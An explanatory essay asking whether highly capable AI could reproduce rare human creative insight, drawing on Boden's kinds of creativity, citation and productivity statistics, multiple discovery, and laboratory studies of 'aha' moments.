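# Whether highly capable AI would reproduce rare human creative insight

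## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a neural network, a computer program loosely modeled on the brain's connected cells, that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of human writing. Most of that writing records routine thought, in which people apply familiar patterns and methods to chat, draft a contract or run another version of a standard experiment. A small part records insight, a new idea that changes how people see a problem and makes it solvable. A much smaller part records great insight that a whole field later builds on, such as Darwin's natural selection or Einstein's relativity.

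A system that learns to predict human writing more and more accurately might become a faultless version of the average writer, since most of the writing it learns from is average. Or it might reach the level of the best human thinking, since its training data includes that too, and a perfect predictor would have to predict Einstein's writing as accurately as everyone else's.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a clear case for doubt in his essay *The Einstein AI model* (2025). Wolf had been a straight-A student but turned out to be a mediocre researcher who could invent little that wasn't already in a book. He concluded that people are wrong to picture Newton or Einstein as scaled-up good students. Copernicus put the sun at the centre despite all he had been taught, but Wolf thinks language models mostly fill gaps between things people already know. He later told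 Fortune (2025) that in discovery and in art people want the most interesting result, which is rarely the most likely one.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, still listed mathematical and scientific problems that require "novel insight" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By December 2026, leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 run long technical projects in large teams and have solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers. The computer checks collected in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found no errors.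 Yet Mackenzie's *Can AI Truly Match Human Creativity?* (2025) reports that models of the GPT-4 generation beat the average person on a standard creativity test but lost to the most creative people. These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because the question is really several questions.

### Three separate questions

The rarity of great insight is a question about people that can be studied without computers. Wolf guesses that paradigm shifts come once or twice a year and account for most of a century's scientific progress. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that the gap between mediocre ability and genius may be many times the entire range of ability below mediocre. Its evidence includes a sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The page also notes that such gaps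 may not be common.

A large gap in creative results need not mean a different kind of mind. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden insisted that creativity is a feature of ordinary human intelligence, not a special faculty of an elite. She granted that a few people, including Alan Turing, have repeatedly come up with valued new ideas. But she compared this to differences in tennis ability, where one must understand how an amateur plays before one can understand a Wimbledon champion.

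The second question is whether more capable AI systems would produce great insight. It is easy to misjudge the standard for this. Boden recalls that Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, warned his colleagues against "the superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring AI a failure because it falls short of the heights of human intelligence. Most people also fall short of those heights, so a system could outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything and still leave this question open.

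Would more capable AI systems also be more humanlike than today's? "Humanlike" here means resembling people in errors, internal representations or methods, rather than performing as well as they do. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to reach high performance without resembling people in these ways. They use "strange intelligence" for a system that is superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and that may, within a single field, combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. Gwern Branwen's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls language models the most humanlike AI software yet built, but also lists ways they differ from people. A model can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost no person can do. It also needs vastly more text than a child hears, and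 still makes baffling errors on subjects its training data covers well. More capability could remove these differences or widen them.

### What "reproduce" can mean

The question of whether AI would reproduce great insight can mean at least three things. A system might produce ideas as good as the best human ones, reach such ideas by the same kind of thinking, or reach them as often as the best people do.

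An AI system could reach the same insight as a person through a very different process. In an invented case, chemists have wondered for twenty years why a certain reaction works in some laboratories and fails in others, and all of them have studied the metal catalyst. One chemist notices that the failures follow purchases of new glassware and correctly suspects that old flasks shed traces of a second metal. An AI system given the same data writes out ten million possible explanations, most of them nonsense, and runs each through a simulator. Only the explanation about the old flasks survives. The simulator serves as a checker, which is anything that can separate good candidate ideas from bad ones, such as a proof-checking program, an experiment or an expert.

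The system's answer is as good as the chemist's, but the system found it by trying everything, not by noticing something odd about the glassware. Suppose the chemist then solves four of the next twenty such puzzles, while the system solves none because the simulator cannot test the right answers. The system has then matched the quality of the chemist's answer once, but not the chemist's method or how often the chemist succeeds.

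Whether an AI system or a person has insights more often can also depend on whether frequency is measured per puzzle or per year. A system that solves one puzzle in a hundred does far worse per puzzle than this chemist. But if it can attempt ten thousand puzzles a year, it solves a hundred, far more than any chemist does.

People disagree about which meaning matters. The psychologist Mark Runco told Mackenzie that intention plays an important role in human creativity, and that current models merely respond to what a person wants from them. On that view, a brilliant output proves little about whether a model is creative. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord helped devise the Lovelace Test, which a system passes only if its designer cannot explain what it produced. Boden considered whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question and set it aside. She observed that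 some programs produce creative results while working in ways that have little to do with a mind. Researchers can at least examine results and methods, whatever they decide about intention.

"Reproduce" can also mean, more literally, finding again what somebody has already found. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. Her example of the first kind is BACON, a family of programs from the 1970s onwards that recovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the measurements scientists had used centuries before. A rediscovery can take as much thought as a discovery. The comparison is harder to make for language models because their training data usually contains the answer. Wolf proposes testing a model on a recent discovery missing from its training data, to see whether it starts asking the right questions, but admits that this is difficult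 when the data contains nearly everything people know.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

Boden sorted creative ideas by how they come about, and researchers on AI still use her scheme.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not linked before. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example, because people already knew about both hearts and pumps.

Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Mostly unspoken rules define the space, and the explorer looks for what they permit. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37, a celebrated move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. The move surprised experts but obeyed every rule.

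Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, closed the string into a ring, and opened the field of aromatic chemistry. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden describes the deepest cases as those in which people think something that their earlier conceptual spaces had made impossible.

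In Boden's account, great insight need not be transformational. Shakespeare's images are combinations, and even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened. Transformational creativity also has no sharp border. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is deep or just a tweak.

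That judgement divides people over AI. Wolf dismisses move 37 as a straight-A student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He thinks an Einstein-level act would be more like inventing Go. He also expected AI to produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' before long, but said this would not count as a paradigm shift. A new field of mathematics, built on a link between areas nobody had connected, would be closer to one. Whether a proof of a famous conjecture answers Wolf's objection therefore depends on the ideas it contains.

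Boden had made a similar point about BACON. Its programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Galileo and his successors first had to wonder whether mathematics described the physical world at all, and Boden thought that question may have been the real breakthrough. But she did think programs could change their own rules. A University of Sussex team trying to produce an oscillator used a program that made random changes to electronic circuits and kept the best. It produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor.

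In 2009 Boden thought that, of her three kinds of creativity, the combinational kind was the hardest for AI. A computer could make new combinations "until kingdom come", but it lacked the world knowledge that people use to judge which ones are worth having. Training on text from across the internet has since supplied much of that knowledge. The problem of picking out the valuable combinations is still a useful way to think about current systems. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns each of Boden's kinds into a search procedure for a language model. The first borrows structure from elsewhere, the second varies a solution under fixed rules, and the third alters the rules.

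Other people decide whether an idea is valuable, and they can take a long time to recognize it. Doctors, for example, reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever. Great insight is the kind that a field later builds on, so nobody can yet be sure which ideas of 2026 will qualify.

### How an AI system is made and used

In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict text. The developer cuts the text into small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. The network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections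 to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across all the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful or correct.

Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour. Developers may continue the training on selected examples, such as good answers to medical questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences, which shifts the model towards answers people like. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a checker that tests whether the answer is right, so nobody needs to have written the solution beforehand. Developers also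 train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so the models can break a hard problem into parts and try another approach when one fails.

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. To generate a passage, a program picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how often the program picks unlikely pieces. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent.

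| Temperature | Likeliest word | Second word | Unlikeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |

Lowering a language model's temperature setting favours the obvious continuation, while raising it gives unlikely words more chance, though most of them are wrong. The same model can therefore look dull or wild without any change in what it has learned.

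People increasingly use models as agents, connected by software to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line so that they can plan, act, look at the outcome and continue with little supervision. Agents can also divide work among themselves. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. Their task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier version. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. Each helper worked in its own sealed-off computer, and an automatic grader checked the proofs.

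The team finished in 28.7 hours, but it followed a route devised by humans, so the run is better evidence of coordinated work than of insight. Coordination had been difficult in the earlier version, which took 11 days with a researcher directing it. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The larger team used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and log finished work.

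## How rare great insight is in the record of human achievement

A team of 1,000 AI agents can try far more ideas than one person can. Whether that would make great insight more likely depends partly on why it is rare among people. Perhaps only a few minds are capable of it, or perhaps many are, and the famous ones tried more often, had better luck or arrived when the groundwork was ready. Researchers have spent a century counting papers, citations, prizes and repeated discoveries. These counts don't measure insight itself, but some of them are hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on a few extraordinary minds.

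### Counts of papers and citations

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka published a count of how many papers chemists write. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) describes his method. He took the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, tallied the entries under every name beginning with A or B, and credited only the senior author of a joint paper. That gave him 6,891 chemists. Lotka's law, in its usual form, is

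share of authors with *n* papers ≈ 0.61/*n*²

where the constant (exactly 6/π²) makes the shares add up to one. So about 61 per cent of authors write one paper, 15 per cent write two and 7 per cent write three. Adding up the shares from ten papers onwards gives about 6 per cent of authors, and from a hundred papers onwards about 0.6 per cent. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed: extreme values are far commoner than under a bell curve, so a few cases hold much of the total.

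The exponent in Lotka's law varies between fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) puts it at 2.84 for papers on artificial intelligence, where about 81 per cent of authors wrote only one. Even for Lotka's own chemists, the inverse-square law predicts too many highly prolific authors. In *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, Smolinsky (2015) got a significantly better fit by multiplying the formula by a factor that shrinks as the number of papers grows. The factor barely changes the predicted number of chemists with five papers, but it cuts the number with a hundred by more than 80 per cent. The inverse-square law predicts that about 42 of the 6,891 chemists wrote a hundred papers or more, while Smolinsky's version predicts about five. Some chemists were still extremely prolific, and the most prolific had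 346 papers.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more dramatic rule in 1963. Price's law holds that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors, or 10 people in a field of 100 and 100 in a field of 10,000. Egghe and Rousseau (1986), in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*, found that this agrees with Lotka's law only in an extreme case, in which the top author of a 10,000-person field has written about 6,000 papers. At the opposite extreme, the top author has written about 80, and half the papers come from about 1,000 people, or roughly *N*^0.75 in a field of *N* authors.

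Price's law has also fit the data poorly. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, built a distribution that obeys the law exactly and found no empirical support for it. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* (2026) covers 14,660 authors. Price's law predicts that about 121 of them would write half the papers, but the 309 most prolific contributed to only about 24 per cent.

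Citations are a slightly better measure of insight than paper counts, because they show that other people used the work. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, examined about 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 per cent published in all 16 years, but they accounted for 41.7 per cent of all papers and 87.1 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Some of them presumably run large laboratories and put their names on work that others did, so the figures are better evidence of where influential papers come from than of who had the ideas.

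### Star performers

The same lopsidedness appears well outside science. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged the usual assumption in management research that performance at work follows a bell curve. They gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They counted the researchers' articles in the top five journals of 54 fields over nine and a half years, and used measures such as award nominations, elections won and career points for the others. They then compared the number of people far above average with the number a bell curve would predict.

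| Group | People | Mark of a star | Bell curve predicts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more articles | 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | more than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| US House members | 8,976 | more than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that performance follows a power law, of which Lotka's law is an example. A power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 academic fields, all 42 groups of entertainers and 31 of 42 groups of politicians. But they compared only these two curves, so the results don't establish that performance follows a power law.

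In a later, wider comparison, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) tested seven curves on 229 samples and found that a curve with an exponential tail fit best in 75 per cent of them. Such a curve is still lopsided, but its tail falls away faster than a power law's. According to Joo and colleagues, a pure power law would suggest that a few people have enormous, unpredictable jumps in output, while an exponential tail suggests that some people add more than others in each period and the gap builds up. The evidence from citations is similarly mixed. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, rejected the power law in about half of the scientific fields he tested.

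Beck, Beatty and Sackett made a more basic objection in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), arguing that much of the skew comes from how researchers measure performance. For example, a sample should cover the full range of performers, but O'Boyle and Aguinis's sample of researchers included only people who had already published in a top journal. If ability followed a bell curve and only people at its upper end published in such journals, the sample would show just the downward slope on the right, which looks heavily skewed. When Beck and colleagues used measures that met their criteria, the bell curve fitted better.

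Both sides could be right, because people may differ modestly in how well they work on a given day but enormously in what they have produced after thirty years. The historical record of great insight consists of long-run results, which are poor evidence that the minds behind them differ just as much.

### Rare minds or many attempts

On the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's account, great scientific ideas would be rare even if every scientist were equally gifted. He treats an idea as a combination of existing ones and scores its creativity by multiplying three ratings, roughly for originality, usefulness and surprise. An idea that scores 0.9 for originality and surprise but 0.1 for usefulness therefore gets only 0.08. As Simonton explains in *Scientific Creativity*, adding the ratings would give a bell curve with most ideas in the middle, but multiplying them puts most ideas near zero and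 leaves a long, thin tail of very creative ones. He adds that scientists mostly rely on established expertise, and that the resulting work may be publishable but isn't innovative at all.

Simonton's equal-odds rule carries the thought over to careers. It holds that each work a person produces has, on average, the same chance of becoming a hit, so that

expected hits = hit rate × number of works.

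If one paper in fifty becomes a hit, a physicist who writes 50 papers can expect one hit and a physicist who writes 200 can expect four. The second has only made more attempts, though they may look like a rarer mind. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* describes what else should be true if this hit rate is the same for everyone. Scientists who publish more should have papers of the same average quality as those who publish less. They should also differ more from one another in the total quality of their work, so that a plot of total quality against quantity spreads out like a tilted funnel.

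Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared members of the US National Academy of Sciences with themselves in different years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. In a member's more productive years, the best paper had more citations than in other years and the worst paper had fewer. We would expect this pattern if each paper's citations were a random draw from the same distribution, because more draws make both very high and very low results more likely.

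The odds do not look equal between people, though. The scientists who published every year had 41.7 per cent of the papers, and would have had about the same share of the most cited ones if every paper had the same chance. They had 87.1 per cent, so their hit rate was about nine times that of everyone else. Large teams and fame could explain part of that gap. Even in simple idea-listing tasks, *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports that the link between how many ideas people produce and how good those ideas are depends on openness to experience, a personality trait.

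The best-known attempt to separate a scientist's ability from luck is a study of 2,887 physicists by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They listed each physicist's papers in order of publication and found that the most cited paper was equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, which they call the random-impact rule. Scientists tend to have their greatest successes when young mainly because they publish most then.

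Sinatra and colleagues then modelled the citations a paper collects in its first ten years as a product:

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the luck of a particular paper, drawn for each paper from a distribution that is the same for every scientist. *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays constant for a whole career. Both follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms form bell curves. *Author Impact* (2020) sets out how to estimate *Q* by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of the luck factor, and reversing the logarithm. If the typical luck factor is 4 and a scientist's typical paper gets 20 citations, that scientist's *Q* is 5. A paper with a luck factor of 100 would then get 500 citations, compared with 100 for a scientist whose *Q* is 1.

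A model without *Q* fits the data worse. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes the one that Sinatra and colleagues tested, in which each paper's citation count is drawn at random from the same distribution for all scientists. That model can't explain why some scientists write one highly cited paper after another. The data therefore suggest that nobody can predict which of a scientist's papers will be cited most, but that some scientists have better prospects with every paper they write.

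Later work has mostly upheld this, with some qualifications. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same structure in film, music and books. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the random-impact rule for scientists in general, but not for American academics in the years around tenure, when their incentives change sharply. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) shows that a streak can start at any point in a career, but that a person's best works tend to come close together, which suggests that the success of one work isn't quite independent of the success of the others.

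### What citations and fame reward

*Q* may reflect talent, but Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how far it depends on factors such as education and institution. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) stresses this point. The equation would be the same if *Q* measured the prestige of someone's university.

Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, took this point further using the arts data of Janosov and colleagues. The correlation between a work's popularity and its quality ratings was 0.15 for films and 0.022 for books, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Simkin concluded that if *Q* is an ability at all, it is more like a talent for marketing. That may be too harsh, since audience ratings are also an unreliable measure of quality, and scientists have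 more reason than film-goers to care whether something is correct. Still, *Q* is weak evidence about great insight because it doesn't distinguish a great novelist from a well-advertised one.

Fame also brings more fame, because well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The sociologists Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman named this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that more will be given to everyone who already has. In a study of Dutch research funding, applicants who scored just above the cut-off for a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it, although reviewers had rated the two groups almost identically. Citations can also lead to more citations. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80 per cent of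 their citations from other papers' lists, according to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*.

Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) that this kind of feedback can produce a heavy tail without any differences in talent. Imagine 10,000 urns, each with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a success, and the ball goes back with another red one, which makes the next success more likely. Drawing black counts as a failure and ends the draws from that urn. Half the urns fail on the first draw, a third of those that remain fail on the second, then a quarter of the rest, and so on. The number of urns that reach at least *n* successes is 10,000/(*n* + 1), so about 100 urns reach 99 or more, even though all 10,000 started out the same.

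Price's urns show that we can't tell from Lotka's law alone whether scientists are interchangeable. Any count of papers also measures output rather than insight. Someone can publish a hundred competent variations on a standard experiment, while Gregor Mendel's great work on heredity consists essentially of one paper, which biologists mostly ignored for over thirty years.

### Discoveries made more than once

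Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Two people should rarely have the same great idea at about the same time if such ideas depend on singular minds. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Merton collected 264 cases, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". On this view, a discovery credited to one person is often one that others were also pursuing until they heard it had been made.

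Simonton, who spent a decade gathering 1,434 cases, thought chance could explain much of the pattern. Suppose many people could make a given discovery and each has a small, independent chance of doing so. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution,

*P*(*k* discoverers) = *μ*ᵏ*e*^(−*μ*)/*k*!

where *μ* is the average number. If *μ* is 1, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer in the period, 37 per cent have exactly one, 18 per cent have two and 8 per cent have three or more. Most discoveries that do get made would have a single discoverer, even though nobody involved was irreplaceable. But over a third of the available ideas would go unfound, which is hardly inevitability. Lists of multiple discoveries can't reveal this, because nobody can list the ideas that no one had.

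Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, put Merton's claim to a much larger test. They used the disruption index, which compares later papers that cite only a given work (*Nᵢ*) with those that cite both the work and its references (*Nⱼ*) and those that cite only its references (*Nₖ*):

*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*)/(*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

A high score means people stopped citing what came before. About 70 per cent of some 41 million journal articles score zero or less, which fits the view that most research builds on existing work and displaces nothing. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, then looked for papers that had displaced the same predecessor, which they treated as multiple discoveries. They found many, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples.

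Li and colleagues' examples of independent discovery vary in strength. A very strong one is from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately took up questions left by Kurt Gödel's work and arrived at equivalent definitions of what can be computed. But Li and colleagues also count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray data. Two papers can also replace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. The historian Thomas Kuhn similarly argued that the people credited with simultaneously discovering energy conservation had found rather different things.

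*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to flag 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers examined 80 of the flagged papers with more than 300 citations and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. That leaves 34 of the 80 as independent discoveries, a sizeable share of this small sample of important work but well below the raw count.

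Li and colleagues also found that Simonton's Poisson curve does not fit. Their own data, Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 cases from a database of protein structures all have long tails, meaning that many people made the same discovery more often than independent chance would produce. One explanation is that discoverers influence one another. Another is that *μ* differs from idea to idea, because some problems are riper and more popular than others. If so, several people might discover a ripe idea within a few years, while nobody discovers an unfashionable one for decades.

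Some ideas don't depend on one particular person, and different people find them even when nobody is competing to be first. *Re-inventing Willis* traces how people kept reinventing the mathematics of success breeding success. George Udny Yule published one version in 1925, and Enrico Fermi found it again in 1949. Price reported a power law for citations in 1965, and two physicists rediscovered it separately in 1997 and 1998.

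### What this implies for a machine that makes many attempts

To the extent that the record reflects fame, it is poor evidence of how rare great insight is. There may have been many people like Wallace who have been forgotten. If so, ordinary human ability is closer to greatness than history books suggest, and an AI may have less far to go. But its ideas would also need somebody's attention, and scientists couldn't read them all if it produced a million theories.

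The equal-odds rule, under which more attempts bring proportionally more hits, applies to finished papers, so it is less encouraging for a machine than it looks. By the time a paper is finished, a scientist has thrown out dozens of bad ideas, worked on a promising one for months and persuaded reviewers to accept it. A machine's raw suggestions have gone through none of that, so its hit rate per suggestion could be thousands of times lower than a scientist's per paper. Whether making more suggestions compensates for this depends on having a checker that can discard the bad ones.

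If something like *Q* is real and reflects ability, the best result improves more slowly as the number of attempts grows. Suppose luck is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The best of 100 attempts then typically has about 12 times the luck of the median attempt, and the best of a million has about 130 times. A machine with a tenth of a great scientist's *Q* would need nearly a million attempts to match the best of that scientist's hundred. Computers can make a million attempts at some kinds of problem but not at others, such as those where each attempt requires a year-long experiment. For these, raising *Q* would be the better plan.

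Simultaneous discovery suggests that many great ideas are within reach of any capable mind with the groundwork, and an AI model trained on most of the published literature has a lot of it. But Simonton's model of discovery counts independent attempts, and a thousand copies of one AI model are trained on the same texts. They may share a blind spot, like the chemists who all studied the catalyst and never thought about the glassware. They could find the ideas within reach very quickly and all miss the same unfashionable one. From the outside, a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem looks the same as no chance, because both produce a long run of failures. Telling them apart requires some idea of what people do when they escape a shared assumption.

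## How insight differs from routine thought

Psychologists disagree about whether escaping a mistaken assumption involves a mental process that routine thought lacks. Some think it does, and they call this process restructuring, a sudden change in how a person represents a problem. The opposing view, called "business as usual", is that the person is thinking in the usual way and happens to succeed.

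### What mathematicians remember

The most famous description of sudden insight comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Around 1880, he had been working hard on a new class of functions when he joined a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He wrote that the idea came "without anything in my former thoughts seeming to have paved the way" (quoted in Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019, *When the Muses Strike*). He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home.

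In 1926 Graham Wallas, an early creativity researcher, divided this kind of experience into four stages. As Mackenzie describes them, a person builds up knowledge, lets the mind wander, has the "aha" moment and then checks the idea. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard defended a similar sequence in his 1945 book on invention in mathematics. For the book, he asked other scientists how they thought, and Einstein replied that he thought mostly in images and had to search for words afterwards.

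Poincaré believed that the flash of insight came from his unconscious mind, which had been combining ideas all along and had passed on only the combinations that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty. On this account, insight is a search followed by a selection, and the person is aware only of the ideas selected.

Such memoirs are weak evidence. Poincaré wrote about the bus ride in 1908, more than 25 years after it happened, and he could only infer what his unconscious mind had been doing. People also have little reason to write about sudden ideas that turned out to be wrong. In Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, the psychologist Carola Salvi warns that the belief in insight may rest on a habit of reporting successes and ignoring failures.

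### Insight in the laboratory

To study insight as it happens, researchers need problems that people can solve in seconds. In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues showed people three words, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, and gave them 30 seconds to find a fourth that goes with each (in this case, *apple*). After each solution, participants reported whether it had come as an insight, which the researchers had described as sudden and obviously right. They reported insight for a little over half of their solutions, so the researchers could compare brain activity when people solved the same kind of puzzle with and without it.

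In brain scans of 13 people, 12 showed more activity in part of the right temporal lobe, near the ear, during insight solutions. The researchers then recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 other people. A burst of fast activity over the same area began about 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a button to signal that they had an answer. About a second before that burst, a slower rhythm increased over the back of the head on the right, which may mean the brain was blocking out visual input so that a faint idea could gain strength.

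Jung-Beeman and colleagues think the right side of the brain responds to a word by weakly activating many distant associations, while the left side strongly activates a few close ones. *Pine* suggests trees far more than apples, and *crab* suggests the sea. But *pine*, *crab* and *sauce* all weakly suggest *apple*, and those weak signals can add up until the person becomes aware of the answer. Earlier experiments support the idea that people make progress on a puzzle before they are aware of it. People who had not yet solved a puzzle read its solution faster than they read an unrelated word, especially when the words appeared on the left of their visual field, which the right side of the brain processes.

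The psychologist Janet Metcalfe found another difference in the 1980s by asking people to rate, at regular intervals, how close they felt to a solution. They could tell when they were getting near the answer to a routine mathematics problem, but had almost no warning before they solved an insight puzzle.

None of this establishes that the active brain region causes insight. Researchers have tested this by passing a weak electric current through the region, with conflicting results. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (2017) reports no significant effect on verbal insight, while *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving* (2020) reports an improvement. Even a clear improvement would be consistent with the business-as-usual view, because an ordinary search through memory could also depend on that region.

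### Right and wrong flashes

Sudden answers are more often right than reasoned ones, at least on short puzzles. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, gave people about 15 seconds for each puzzle. On word puzzles, 94 per cent of insight answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of those people had worked out. On scrambled-picture puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, found a similar gap among more than 400 people solving three-word puzzles, but only 63 per cent of the insight answers were correct.

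Salvi and colleagues explain why insights are more often correct than reasoned answers by saying that insight is all or nothing. When time runs out, someone reasoning towards an answer can offer a half-finished one, while someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer. In their word puzzles, 34 per cent of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from reasoning. Part of the advantage of insight is therefore that people who don't have one give no answer, which makes the feeling of insight a rough check on whether an answer is right.

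Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, confirmed that people also have "aha" moments about wrong answers. Like true insights, these false ones mainly involved pleasure, suddenness and certainty, but they were weaker on average and more surprising. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, produced them deliberately by using related words to steer people towards a wrong answer. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, some participants insisted that a wrong answer was right even after comparing it with the correct one. They had rated the "aha" feeling higher for those answers than for the mistakes they admitted.

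Wiley and Miller (2026) report a more damaging result for the laboratory studies in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually mislead people. In one, the solver has to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. Many people try to move three coins from the top, but the solution is to move the corners. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, worked for up to three minutes, and then rated how much the solution felt like an "aha" moment.

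That feeling was strongest in students whose first move was right. If it signalled restructuring, it should have been strongest in those who began with a wrong move and then saw the problem differently. On the coin puzzle, 29 per cent of attempts succeeded after a correct first move, but only 5 per cent after a wrong one. Wiley and Miller conclude that the feeling depends more on success than on restructuring, although they can't rule out that some students restructured the problem before writing anything down.

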